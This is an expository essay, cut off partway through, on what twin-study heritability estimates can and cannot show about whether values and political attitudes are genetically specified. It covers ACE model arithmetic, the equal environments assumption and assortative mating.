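# What heritability estimates reveal about genetic specification of values

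## What a heritability estimate measures

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait between people is associated with differences in their genes. Breeders use it to predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection, and psychologists apply it to traits such as intelligence and personality. *Political Attitude and Fertility* dates the first evidence of a genetic contribution to social attitudes to 1974. Researchers have since estimated heritability for opinions on the death penalty, for moral judgements and for broad personal goals. Most of these estimates are well above zero.

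A heritability estimate does not show that people's values are genetically specified in the way their eye colour is, although that may be true of some values. Twin researchers have studied both values and attitudes. A value is a broad, lasting goal, such as security or equality, while an attitude is a judgement for or against something particular, such as the death penalty.

### A share of the variation

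The calculation starts from variance, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If three people score 2, 4 and 6 on a questionnaire about respect for tradition, their average is 4. The squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, and the variance is the average of those, about 2.7. If all three had scored 4, the variance would be zero.

Geneticists split this spread into a part that goes with people's genes and a part that goes with their environments, where "environment" means everything that isn't genetic. Heritability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry sets out, is then a simple fraction:

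heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability runs from 0 to 1. Steven Byrnes's *Heritability*, an essay for beginners, suggests getting a feel for it by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA and asking how much of the variation in a trait would disappear. Most of the variation in eye colour would go, and some of the variation in height. People would still speak just as many different native languages, so the heritability of native language is zero.

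Broad-sense heritability is the fraction of a trait's variance that comes from all genetic effects, including dominance and epistasis, while narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects. Suppose a gene for height in some plant has two variants, A and a, and each plant carries two copies of the gene. If aa plants are 1 unit tall, Aa plants 1.5 and AA plants 2, each A adds half a unit, so the effect is additive. If Aa plants are already as tall as AA plants, the second A adds nothing, which is an example of dominance. Epistasis occurs when one gene alters the effect of another.

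Dividing variance between genes and environment is itself a simplification. The same gene may matter more in one environment than in another, and people with certain genes may tend to end up in certain environments. Each possibility adds a term to the total variance. Many evolutionary biologists assume these extra terms are small. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that they are not, and that dividing variance between genes and environment is therefore uninformative. Most philosophers of biology have sided with Lewontin, though some have disagreed vocally. Twin researchers have continued to estimate the split.

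### From twin correlations to three numbers

Researchers study twins because they can't assign genomes to people at random and see what those people come to believe. Identical twins share virtually all their DNA, while fraternal twins, like other full siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude than fraternal twins are, the extra DNA they share is the likely explanation.

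The ACE model, the standard tool of twin research since the late 1970s, turns that suspicion into numbers. A stands for additive genetic effects. C, for "common", is the shared environment: non-genetic influences that make people raised in the same family more alike. E is the non-shared environment, which takes in everything non-genetic that makes them differ, including plain error in the measurement. Set the total variance at 1, so that A + C + E = 1. Now write rMZ for the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. A correlation of this kind equals the share of the variance that the two members of a pair have in common. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common; fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

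rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves ½A. Doubling that gives the heritability, and the other two quantities follow:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

The best-known data on political attitudes come from the "Virginia 30,000", a set of roughly 30,000 American adults, about half of them twins and most of the rest their relatives. In 1986 they received a postal questionnaire that included the two words "school prayer", to which they could answer "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree". Among women, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues (2010), in *Not by Twins Alone*, report a correlation of .66 between identical twins and .46 between fraternal twins. So:

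A = 2(.66 − .46) = .40

C = 2(.46) − .66 = .26

E = 1 − .66 = .34

On these assumptions, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in these women's attitudes to school prayer (64% in a fuller model of the same families), shared environment for 26%, and whatever made identical twins disagree for the remaining 34%. The men's correlations, .67 for identical twins and .45 for fraternal twins, give similar figures of 44%, 23% and 33%.

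Part of that remainder is measurement error rather than a real effect of the environment. The researchers asked nearly 4,000 of the older twins the same questions again about two years later and used the changes in their answers to estimate this error. It made up about 14% of the variance for school prayer, a subject on which people know what they think, but 38% for women and 53% for men on property taxes.

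Alford, Funk and Hibbing had earlier applied the same three formulas to the Virginia twins, with both sexes pooled, in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). The table shows some of their results. Their figures can differ by .01 from those calculated from the printed correlations, presumably because they rounded only the final results.

| Item | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
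| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School prayer | .66 | .46 | .41 | .25 | .34 |
| Property tax | .47 | .27 | .41 | .06 | .53 |
| Abortion | .64 | .52 | .25 | .39 | .36 |
| Pacifism | .34 | .15 | .38 | −.04 | .66 |
| Party affiliation | .55 | .48 | .14 | .41 | .45 |

The method does not produce high heritabilities for every trait. Twins of both kinds resembled each other almost equally in their choice of party, so the formulas attribute most of that resemblance to the family. The estimate depends on the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, however high or low both are. Identical twins agreed about abortion nearly as much as they did about school prayer, but the heritability for abortion is far lower because fraternal twins agreed about it too.

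For pacifism, the estimated shared environment is minus 4%, although a real share of variance can't be negative. The negative estimate may be due to chance alone, but genetic dominance would also produce one. Fraternal twins share only a quarter of the dominance variance, so where dominance exists, the formula for A overestimates additive variance by one and a half times the dominance variance, and the formula for C underestimates the shared environment by half the dominance variance. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the heritability formula is named after, rejected it as inadequate because it ignores dominance variance. In the Virginia data the problem looks modest. Hatemi and colleagues checked all 28 attitude items for each sex, and in only ten of the 56 comparisons was the identical-twin correlation more than double the fraternal one, which would suggest dominance. In those ten it was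 only slightly more than double.

The shared environment must also contribute equally to the resemblance of identical and fraternal twins, parents must not choose each other for the trait in question, and twins must be like everybody else in the relevant respect. If these conditions hold, Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *How to estimate heritability*, regard comparing twin correlations as a reliable way to estimate heritability. Whether they hold for political and moral attitudes has long been disputed. This section assumes for now that they do, because the harder problem is what a perfectly accurate estimate would mean.

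### Arms, earrings and values that everybody holds

Heritability concerns only how much genes explain the differences between people in a trait. A trait can therefore be built by genes and still have a heritability close to zero, as the number of arms a person has does. Almost everyone has two, and most people with fewer had an accident or a problem in the womb. As Byrnes points out, if everyone in the world had identical DNA, the variation in number of arms would shrink only a little.

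The philosopher Ned Block made the same point about fingers and toes in his essay on race and IQ, *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), and added an opposite example, wearing earrings. When American women wore earrings and men did not, whether a person wore them depended almost entirely on whether that person had two X chromosomes. Heritability was therefore high, even though no gene codes for wearing earrings. Once men began wearing them too, heritability presumably fell, although no one's DNA had changed.

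Suppose almost everyone in a population thinks it wrong to abandon a baby, and the few who answer otherwise have misread the question. One twin's misreading does not make the other's more likely, so the correlations for identical and fraternal twins are both near zero, and so is the heritability estimate, which is twice the difference between them. (If literally everyone agreed, there would be no variance to divide, and heritability would be undefined.) The estimate would be the same whether natural selection had fixed this conviction in every human brain or every society taught it with complete success.

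The values with the best claim to being inborn are arguably those on which people hardly differ, and twin studies can barely detect them. Questionnaire writers also have little reason to include items that everyone answers the same way. Anyone who looks for inborn values by searching for high heritabilities is therefore likely to miss these.

### How researchers measure values, and what they find

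Most of the evidence comes from three families of questionnaire. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys are designed to measure values themselves, which they arrange along two dimensions. One runs from self-transcendence (concern for others) to self-enhancement (achievement and power), and the other from openness to change to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). In one version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read a description of a person in a sentence or two and say how similar they are to that person, which is simple enough for children. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, gave it to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11.

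The Wilson-Patterson list, the source of the school prayer item, measures attitudes. Its fullest version has 50 entries, each a word or short phrase, ranging from disarmament and socialism to pajama parties and nudist camps. Researchers usually shorten the list and adapt it to the country being studied. Alford, Funk and Hibbing used 28 items, scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and summed the scores into an index of conservatism.

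Moral foundations questionnaires are based on a theory that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, which holds that moral judgement rests on at least five separate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The theory predicts that each concern is heritable, but the evidence conflicts. The political scientist Kevin Smith and his co-authors found little evidence of heritability in a twin study. Haidt replied, in a review on the website The Righteous Mind, that the study's first wave had measurement problems that no later data could fix. Zakharin and Bates (2022) then ran two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total and found heritability, at least for two broad clusters of concerns, one about protecting individuals and one about binding groups together.

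Haidt's complaint is self-interested, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Random error lowers both twin correlations. If the school prayer item had been noisy enough to halve them, to .33 and .23, the heritability estimate would have dropped from .40 to .20 with no change in the women's opinions. When researchers add up many items, the quirks of each cancel out and the estimate rises. Alford and colleagues found an average heritability of .32 for the 28 single items and .43 for the index made from them, higher than for any one item. Some of the variation among published estimates surely comes from differences in measurement error rather than in genes.

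Most heritability estimates for adults lie between .3 and .6. Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7%. Because that range excludes non-significant estimates, its lower end is probably too high. The review also found that the shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and that the non-shared environment influenced every value. For political attitudes, *Political Attitude and Fertility* cites a range of .30 to .64 across various measures and cultures. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* lists earlier estimates for conservatism of .65 for men and .45 for women in one analysis of the Virginia families, and .56 among Minnesota twins raised apart.

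### Three questions that one number seems to answer

A heritability estimate such as .40 measures how much of the difference between people genes account for. It does not measure how hard a value is to change or whether genes specify what the value is, although readers tend to draw both conclusions from it.

A heritability estimate describes a population at a particular time, not any individual in it. If opinions on school prayer are 40% heritable, that does not mean that 40% of a given woman's opinion came from her genes and 60% from her surroundings. Dividing her opinion this way would be a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. A trait in one person has no variance, and so no heritability. Block quotes Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a much disputed book about IQ, making this mistake when he told an interviewer that 60% heritability means 60%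 of the IQ in any given person.

The average level of a heritable trait can change, as IQ shows. Studies of white populations in the United States and northern Europe put the heritability of IQ at around 60%, yet the average score of Dutch 18-year-olds rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, much too fast for genetic change to have played a part. Adding 21 points to everyone's score would leave every twin correlation, and therefore the heritability, unchanged. A heritable value could change in the same way. If everyone in a country shifted against school prayer by the same amount, twin studies before and after would produce the same estimate of .40.

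Individuals' political attitudes also change over time. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) followed twins over ten years and found that environmental influences explained the changes in their ideology. The shared environment alone explained changes on social questions, while both shared and nonshared environments explained changes on economic ones. This finding covers only the changes that happened, and does not show how much anyone could have changed under pressure or with help. A trait with low heritability can also be hard to change. For example, native language has a heritability of zero, but few adults manage to replace theirs with another.

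The twin formulas reveal least about the content of what is inherited, because they contain no information about any gene. The researcher needs to know which pairs are identical, but the calculation makes no other use of DNA. Block notes that the same methods give occupational status a heritability of 40%, though no one supposes that genes code for a job in a circuit factory. The Virginia list has equally clear political examples. Attitudes to nuclear power and to busing (taking children to schools in other districts to end racial segregation) each had a heritability of .26, about the same as attitudes to abortion. As Hatemi and colleagues observe, such issues had existed for a generation or two, far too short a time for genes specific to them to evolve, so whatever the twins inherited was not an opinion about busing.

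Genes could still influence something with more general content. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes may affect how people perceive outsiders or how sharply they react to threats, and that a particular culture then attaches these reactions to issues such as busing or a border wall. That may be right, but we would expect the same correlations, and so the same estimate of .26, if the relevant genes influenced something with no political content, such as how long a person stays in school, and schooling then shaped the attitudes.

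Block counts a trait as genetically determined if the genes code for it and it develops in any normal environment, as five fingers do. A value could fully meet this criterion and still have a heritability of zero. The definition depends heavily on what counts as "normal", a notion Block admits is informal. But it suggests that better evidence would show how a value develops in people with very different upbringings, which a comparison of twins from the same society can hardly do.

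## Whether identical twins resemble each other because they are treated alike

The twin formulas work only if the shared environment, C, makes identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree. But parents dress identical twins alike more often than fraternal twins, and identical twins are more likely to have the same friends and attend the same classes. If these experiences also make their opinions more alike, the estimate for genes will include some of the effect of environment.

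Twin researchers therefore rely on the equal environments assumption. It holds that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait being studied, except as a result of their genes. For example, dressing identical twins alike does not bias a study of political views if clothes have no effect on those views. And if the twins' genes lead other people to treat them alike, defenders of the method count the effects of that treatment as genetic.

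### The size of the error

Suppose the shared environment contributes C to the correlation between fraternal twins and C + d to the correlation between identical twins. Then:

rMZ = A + C + d

rDZ = ½A + C

2(rMZ − rDZ) = A + 2d

The usual formula doubles the whole gap between the two correlations, including d, the part that genes did not produce, so it overestimates heritability by 2d. Felson (2014), in *What can we learn from twin studies?*, writes the first two equations in much the same way, with a separate shared environment term for each kind of twin.

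Among the Virginia women, the correlations for school prayer were .66 for identical twins and .46 for fraternal twins, and the formula gave a heritability of .40. If d is .05, the true heritability is .30. The shared environment then contributes .36 for identical twins and .31 for fraternal twins, rather than the .26 the formula gives. Both sets of numbers fit the two correlations exactly, so the correlations alone can't show which set is right.

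d would have to be .20 to explain away the whole .40, but only .13 to explain away the heritability of .26 for attitudes to busing.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Alford and colleagues (2005) report that identical twins raised together are often less alike in behaviour than those raised apart, presumably because twins who share a home try harder to differ from each other. That would make d negative and the heritability estimate too low. But fraternal twins may also try to differ, and if they do so more than identical twins, the estimate will be too high.

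### Treatment that the twins' own genes evoke

Hardly anyone now claims that identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar environments. Joseph (2013), in *The Use of the Classical Twin Method*, collects figures from older studies on how close twins are. In a Norwegian study from 1967, parents had brought up 72% of identical pairs "as a unit", compared with 19% of fraternal pairs. Some confusion of identity in childhood was reported for 90% of identical pairs and 10% of fraternal pairs.

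Joseph, a psychologist in private practice and a long-standing critic of twin research, thinks findings like these should have ended use of the twin method. He shows that until the late 1960s, most twin researchers stated without qualification that identical and fraternal twins had equally similar environments. He argues that once this was plainly false, they saved the assumption by redefining it to cover only environments that affect the trait being studied. He traces this restriction to a 1966 paper on schizophrenia, which offered no justification for it.

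That restriction seems fair, whatever its history. C includes only influences that make twins more alike in the trait, so it never included treatment that has no effect on the trait. Joseph has a better case against the exception for treatment that genes bring about. He calls the argument circular, because researchers who use it assume that genes make identical twins behave alike, which the twin comparison was supposed to establish.

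His most telling example is a study of post-traumatic stress disorder in combat veterans. Identical twins' exposure to combat correlated at .34 and fraternal twins' at .17. Combat is an obvious cause of the disorder, so identical twins were more alike in an environment that affected the trait. The researchers still concluded that the symptoms were substantially inherited, arguing that inherited factors make some people more likely to encounter trauma. If researchers can always explain identical twins' more similar environments this way, it's hard to see what finding about environments could count against the method.

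If people treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, Joseph is right that the argument is circular, since the defender is assuming that genes explain the behaviour. The argument is not circular if people treat them alike because they look alike, since nobody doubts that genes are responsible for the physical resemblance.

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2008), in *Twin Studies, Molecular Genetics, Politics, and Tolerance*, accept that treatment evoked by a person's inherited traits counts as a genetic influence. If people responded differently to someone who is obese or attractive, and those responses shaped that person's politics, genes would influence politics through appearance instead of through the nervous system. Alford and colleagues think this would vindicate the twin results just as well, but they doubt that it happens on any scale, because appearance would have to account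 for roughly 40% of the variation in political attitudes.

This way of classifying the effect is defensible, but it weakens the case that genes specify values. A heritability that arose in this way would depend on how a particular society reacts to faces and bodies, much as the heritability of wearing earrings once depended on the custom that women wore them. Joseph objects to the method on the grounds that identical twins with the same inherited liking for tennis would probably resemble each other in tennis elbow more than fraternal twins do, although there are no genes for tennis elbow. A defender could correctly reply that tennis elbow would then be heritable, but this shows how little we learn about what the genes contain from knowing that a trait is heritable.

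Some treatment happens only to twins. An attractive only child still gets the treatment that attractive children get, but nobody mistakes an only child for a sibling or dresses them to match one. Conley, Rauscher and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability and the Equal Environments Assumption*, grant that the effects of confusing identical twins are technically genetic, but add that counting them as genetic offends common sense and makes the estimates less applicable to people who aren't twins. They also regard any extra influence that identical twins have on each other as simply bias. A reasonable rule would be to count as genetic only what the same genes would cause in a person without a twin, and to put everything else into d.

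### Pairs with more and less similar upbringings

Most tests of the assumption compare twins of the same kind. All identical pairs are equally alike in their DNA, so if similar treatment makes twins similar, the identical pairs whom parents treated most alike should resemble each other most.

In the most cited test of this sort, published in 1976, Loehlin and Nichols used data on American twins who had taken a national scholarship test as high school juniors in 1962. They correlated differences in how parents said they had treated the twins with differences in the twins' personalities, interests and test scores. The average correlation was about .035, and they concluded that the assumption was essentially sound.

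Joseph objected that parents may not like to admit treating their children differently. Felson checked this by reanalyzing the original data using the twins' own reports of how often they had worn similar clothes and shared friends, time and possessions. The average correlation rose to .06, and to .09 when he combined the reports into a single measure. With the combined measure, 40% of the correlations were above .10, compared with fewer than 2% expected by chance. Joseph's objection was right, although the effects Felson found are small.

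Felson also reviewed 25 studies that had tested the assumption, including this one. About 11% of their results showed a statistically significant link between similar environments and similar outcomes, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Most samples had hundreds or thousands of people, enough to detect a large effect. But the outcomes were mainly health, personality and school performance. None were political attitudes, and few studies measured more than one kind of environmental similarity.

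Felson's own, broader analysis used a 1995 national survey of American twins aged 25 to 74 and covered 32 outcomes, including religious beliefs, ethnic prejudice and the sense of obligation to help others. He measured how similar the twins' childhoods had been, how much of their lives they had spent together and how often they now met. He also measured how much they confided in each other and asked each other for advice, which partly answers Joseph's complaint that questions about bedrooms and clothes miss the unusual closeness of identical twins. He then estimated the heritability of each outcome with and without controlling for these similarities.

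With the control, the heritability estimates fell by about 14% on average, excluding neuroticism. The estimate for neuroticism fell from .40 to .28, the only statistically significant fall, but the fall was far from significant when Felson repeated the analysis on data collected about ten years later. A 14% fall would take an estimate of .40 down to about .34, which corresponds to a d of about .03.

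Some of this fall would be expected even without bias. Felson ran 10,000 simulations in which similar environments had no effect, and the estimates still fell by about 7% on average. But the real falls were too widespread to be chance. Heritability dropped by at least 10% for 19 of the 32 outcomes, and no simulation produced more than 17 such drops. Felson concludes that the assumption is probably not strictly true for most traits, but that the bias is modest. He found no sign that social outcomes such as education and religious attendance were more affected than personality.

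Felson's correction could be too large, because if twins who are genetically alike in temperament seek each other's company, controlling for time together removes part of a real genetic effect. It could also be too small, because no questionnaire is likely to capture everything about growing up with an identical twin. Felson estimated that unreliable answers hid at most about 8% of the bias, but that estimate can't cover things he never asked about.

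### Twins who are wrong about which kind they are

A different test uses identical twins who mistakenly believe they are fraternal, often because a doctor or parent said so at birth. If twins become alike because everyone regards them as identical, these pairs should be less alike than other identical twins.

Conley and colleagues looked for such pairs in a large American study of adolescents that included DNA tests. Of 254 same-sex pairs who agreed on whether they were identical or fraternal, 45 were wrong, including 37 identical pairs who thought they were fraternal. The researchers compared the mistaken pairs with those who were right, looking at height, body mass, school grades, and symptoms of depression and attention deficit disorder.

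Heritability was no lower among the mistaken twins. It was considerably higher for depression and attention problems, because identical twins who believed they were fraternal resembled each other more than identical twins who knew the truth. Only the difference for depression was statistically significant. Conley and colleagues say they had expected the opposite result. They also checked whether the mistaken twins thought they were fraternal because they had turned out so different. These pairs had already differed more in weight at birth, which suggests that the mistake usually came first.

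The test's weakness is its small sample. The researchers calculated that if the correlation was .50 in one group of identical twins, it would have to be .71 in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. This difference plays the same role as d, so the test could easily miss a d of .05 and might miss one of .20, which is enough to reduce the heritability of attitudes to school prayer to zero. However, the differences ran in the opposite direction to the one the critics' argument requires, which supports the assumption.

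Two further sets of twins, from Sweden and Minnesota, gave more mixed results. In these sets, the survey researchers, rather than the twins themselves, had made the mistakes about who was identical. Heritability was again generally higher when Conley and colleagues sorted the twins by DNA than when they used the mistaken labels. But in most comparisons, identical twins with the wrong label were somewhat less alike than those with the right one, which they acknowledge could be consistent with a violation of the equal environments assumption.

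Studies of twins who were mistakenly believed to be identical or fraternal had long been disputed. In *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, Beckwith and Morris (2008) argued that all the tests Alford, Funk and Hibbing had cited in support of their political findings were weak, and that much of the evidence in them pointed to violations of the assumption that identical and fraternal twins experience equally similar environments. They objected that the samples were too small and that a belief that twins are fraternal is a poor measure of how they are actually treated. Alford and colleagues replied that the critics had shown no violation for political attitudes and should run the tests they thought necessary. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't answer the objection about sample size.

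### Tests on political attitudes

In 2005, Alford and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that twins who see more of each other are no more alike in their attitudes, including conservatism. The correlation between contact and similarity was slight and negative. Littvay (2012), in *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption violation?*, checked more systematically, using a political survey of Minnesota twins. He tested whether sharing a bedroom, friends or classes, or dressing alike, distorted the estimates for a range of political attitudes. He found a violation at the 5% significance level in 5% of his models, which is what chance would produce if there were no violations. The violations he found raised some heritability estimates and lowered others, with no discernible pattern.

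Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012), in *Biology, Ideology, and Epistemology*, also studied Minnesota twins, 356 identical and 240 fraternal pairs born between 1947 and 1956. They measured ideology with a 28-item version of the Wilson-Patterson list and asked the twins about their childhoods and their current contact with each other. The table gives the correlations in ideology for two of the childhood questions, with the number of pairs in brackets. The last column applies the usual formula to each row.

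| Childhood experience | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always or usually had the same friends | .67 (255) | .46 (101) | .42 |
| Had the same friends less often | .46 (32) | .17 (72) | .58 |
| Always shared a bedroom | .67 (262) | .48 (141) | .38 |
| Shared a bedroom less often | .71 (42) | .17 (41) | 1.08 |

A heritability of 1.08 is impossible, and it shows how erratic correlations from 40 or so pairs can be. The rows with more pairs are more informative. Among twins who always shared a bedroom, or who nearly always had the same friends, identical twins were still a good deal more alike than fraternal twins, so these experiences can't fully explain the gap.

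Shared friends may well explain part of why identical twins are more alike, however. Political views correlated at .46 among fraternal twins who had the same friends and .17 among those who did not, and 89% of identical twins said they "always" or "usually" had the same friends, compared with 58% of fraternal twins. If sharing friends causes the extra similarity, fraternal twins would have had an overall correlation of about .43 instead of .34 had they shared friends as often as identical twins did. The difference, d, is about .09, which would lower the heritability of ideology in this sample from about .62 to .44.

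This is probably close to the largest effect that shared friends could have. Fraternal twins may keep the same friends because they think alike, and the difference between .46 and .17 is barely statistically significant in groups of this size. Still, a d of .09 is three times what Felson's average implies, and it comes from a study whose authors were defending the twin method.

Smith and colleagues concluded that there was "little support" for purely environmental explanations. Joseph objects that they showed only that treatment does not explain the whole gap between identical and fraternal twins, whereas the twin method requires that it explain virtually none of it. He also argues that they merged the answers to their questions into a few broad categories, which could hide a stronger relationship. In his view, their suggestion that like-minded twins stay in closer contact because of their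 genes repeats an old circular argument.

Joseph is right about the target, but his own standard is just as extreme. He wants researchers to reject genetic interpretations of twin studies outright if treatment has any real effect, even though they can correct an estimate that is too high by a known amount. A spouse, a war or unemployment may also affect a person's politics even if sharing a bedroom does not, so it doesn't follow, as Joseph argues, that if the social environment has little effect on the politics of identical twins, it should have little effect on anybody's.

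The timing of the differences also fits poorly with Joseph's explanation. Earlier research described in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* found that identical twins were clearly more alike in conservatism than fraternal twins only after the age of 20, by which time many have left home. Joseph could point to the lasting attachment between identical twins, but treatment by parents looks less plausible as the main cause. Hatemi and colleagues looked for bias in another way, adding parents and ordinary siblings to the analysis so that they could estimate the effect of an environment that only twins share.

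### Similar reactions to the same surroundings

Doron Shultziner's *Genes and Politics* (2013) proposes that identical twins are more alike because the same conditions affect them more similarly, while the content of their beliefs depends entirely on those conditions. For example, identical twins who are both eager to fit in would both become devout in a devout village and secular in a secular city. Fraternal twins, one eager to fit in and the other contrary, would differ from each other in either place. Identical twins would be more alike than fraternal twins in both places, and heritability would be high in both, even though the identical twins' beliefs in the village would be the opposite of those in the city. Shultziner concludes that twin studies can neither prove nor refute a genetic basis for political traits.

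Verhulst and Hatemi (2013), in *Gene-Environment Interplay in Twin Models*, reply that behaviour geneticists have long known about such processes, which they call gene-environment correlation, where people with different genes end up in different environments, and gene-environment interaction, where the same environment affects people with different genes differently. Extended twin models can estimate both. Verhulst and Hatemi also used simulations to measure how much these processes alter the results of ordinary twin comparisons, and conclude that Shultziner's critique adds nothing to the understanding of political traits.

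Twin researchers have the stronger argument about whether genes are involved. In the village example, genes do influence who conforms, and the twin comparison correctly detects that influence. But their reply doesn't address Shultziner's claim that people's surroundings supply all the content of their beliefs. A twin researcher could accept every estimate in the literature and still agree with that claim.

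Wright, Barnes and colleagues (2015) explain in *Mathematical Proof Is Not Minutiae and Irreducible Complexity Is Not a Theory* that when genes interact with an environment both twins share, such as their village, the interaction inflates the heritability estimate, whereas an interaction with something only one twin experiences inflates the estimate for the non-shared environment. They were answering two criminologists who wanted an end to heritability studies of crime. They cite more than 60 tests of the equal environments assumption, most of which went against the critics, and simulations in which the biases from different violations mostly cancelled out or stayed small.

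*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, an article in the genetics newsletter *The Infinitesimal*, is much harsher. It lists the many terms that the ACE model treats as zero or as cancelling out, and warns that failures of the equal environments assumption can severely inflate heritability estimates. Wright and colleagues insist that such disputes leave room only for algebra. But algebra and simulations show what follows from a violation of a given size, and researchers still have to find out how large d is among real twins.

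### Twins and adopted children raised in separate homes

Researchers can avoid the assumption by studying identical twins who were separated at birth and raised in unrelated homes. These twins share their genes but not a household, so the correlation between them is a direct estimate of heritability.

The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, the best-known project of this kind, used the same 28-item conservatism scale as the Virginia survey. Its heritability estimate of .56 falls between the Virginia estimates for women and for men. If similar treatment at home produced most of the heritability found in ordinary twin studies, the estimate from separated twins should have been much lower. Alford and colleagues consider this kind of evidence the most powerful answer to the critics. They add that adoption agencies usually didn't know whether twins were identical, so they could hardly have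 chosen more similar homes for the identical pairs.

Separated twins are rare, however, and the Minnesota researchers had to recruit many of theirs through advertisements. Felson notes that many of the twins had met before they took part. Joseph suspects that twins who volunteer for such a study are more alike than those who don't, which would raise the correlations. Agencies might also place both twins in similar kinds of home. And identical twins raised apart still look alike, so if strangers' reactions to people's appearance affect their attitudes, the estimate still includes that effect.

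Adoption offers another check, because adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. In the Texas Adoption Study, which Felson cites, the personalities of 17-year-olds adopted within days of birth correlated with those of their biological mothers but not with those of their adoptive mothers. This agrees with the twin studies. However, adoption studies may understate the influence of families, because agencies screen out the worst homes. If agencies matched children to families that resembled the biological mother, that would also distort the comparison.

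The evidence from politics is less favourable to the twin method. *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, examined whether the children of political candidates became candidates themselves. It found influences from both before and after birth, and the effects of upbringing were strong. According to the paper, this is hard to reconcile with twin research on political participation, which attributes little or nothing to the shared environment.

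A failure of the equal environments assumption would produce this kind of mismatch. In the school prayer example, a d of .05 raised the estimate for genes and lowered the estimate for the shared environment. But the mismatch could also have other causes. The Swedish study measures what passes from parents to children, which differs from the shared environment of twins. Standing for office is also a rare and public act, and a child can copy it from a parent without sharing the parent's opinions. Twin studies of attitudes themselves often find a substantial effect of the shared environment, as they did for school prayer and abortion.

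Twin estimates can also be checked against DNA from unrelated people. Researchers measure how much DNA these people share and test whether those who share more are also more alike in a trait. Felson reports that such studies have found genetic influence on education and policy preferences, but usually much less than twin studies find. In one comparison, the heritability of years of education was .35 when estimated from twins and .16 when estimated from DNA. The DNA estimate may be lower partly because the measurements miss some genetic variation. Unequal environments could also have inflated the twin estimate, but correcting for a bias of the size Felson measured would lower it only to about .30, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap.

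## Partners who think alike and studies of whole families

The twin formulas also assume that fraternal twins share exactly half of the additive genetic variance, which is true only if their parents are no more alike in the relevant genes than two strangers. But people tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which is called assortative mating. If that resemblance is partly genetic, fraternal twins inherit similar variants from both parents and share more than half of the variance. Identical twins already share all of it, so the difference between the two kinds of twins shrinks and the heritability estimate comes out too low. Unequal environments usually cause the opposite error.

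### How much heritability the formulas miss

Let m be the correlation between partners in some attitude and h² its heritability, and suppose that people choose partners by the attitude itself. Each partner's genes correlate with that partner's own attitude at h, the square root of heritability. The genetic correlation between the partners is therefore h × m × h, or mh².

A child's genetic value is the average of the parents' values plus a random deviation, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Siblings have the average in common but not the deviation. After several generations of steady matching, the population reaches an equilibrium in which the genetic variance no longer changes. The genetic correlation between siblings, as Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik (2025), in *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*,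 give it, is then:

(1 + m h²) ÷ 2

If partners pair at random, m is zero and the formula gives the usual one half. Now suppose that the true heritability is .5, the shared environment has no effect, and partners correlate at .6:

genetic correlation of siblings = (1 + .6 × .5) ÷ 2 = .65

rMZ = .50

rDZ = .65 × .50 = .325

A = 2(.50 − .325) = .35

C = 2(.325) − .50 = .15

A twin study would estimate heritability at .35 and attribute 15% of the variation to the shared environment, which actually explains none. The formulas wrongly assign an amount equal to m h⁴ to the shared environment instead of genes. More similar treatment of identical twins could offset this error in the heritability estimate. If it added .075 to their correlation, the estimate would rise by .15, to the correct .50.

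Matching also increases the genetic variance, because more children receive similar variants from both parents and end up at the extremes. In this example, if couples had always paired at random, the genetic variance would have been 30% smaller and heritability would have been about .41 instead of .50. Marriage customs can therefore raise the heritability of a value without changing any gene's effect.

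### Choice, influence and common background

Partners are far more alike in politics than in personality. Among 5,160 couples in the Virginia survey, Hatemi and colleagues found that partners' scores on the liberal-conservative index correlated at .647, compared with .227 for height, .082 for neuroticism and .005 for extraversion. For single attitudes, the correlations ranged from .253 for censorship to .647 for school prayer. Averages across many samples of couples show the same contrast, about .58 for political values and .08 for extraversion. *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 review, describes assortative mating as small or undetectable for most of the main personality traits. The clearest exception is openness to experience, which is associated with political preferences and religiosity.

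Correlations between partners affect twin estimates only if they reflect genetic similarity. Partners might instead become more alike after they meet, which researchers call convergence. Or a shared background might have shaped them both, for example if people tend to marry within their own town and towns differ in their politics.

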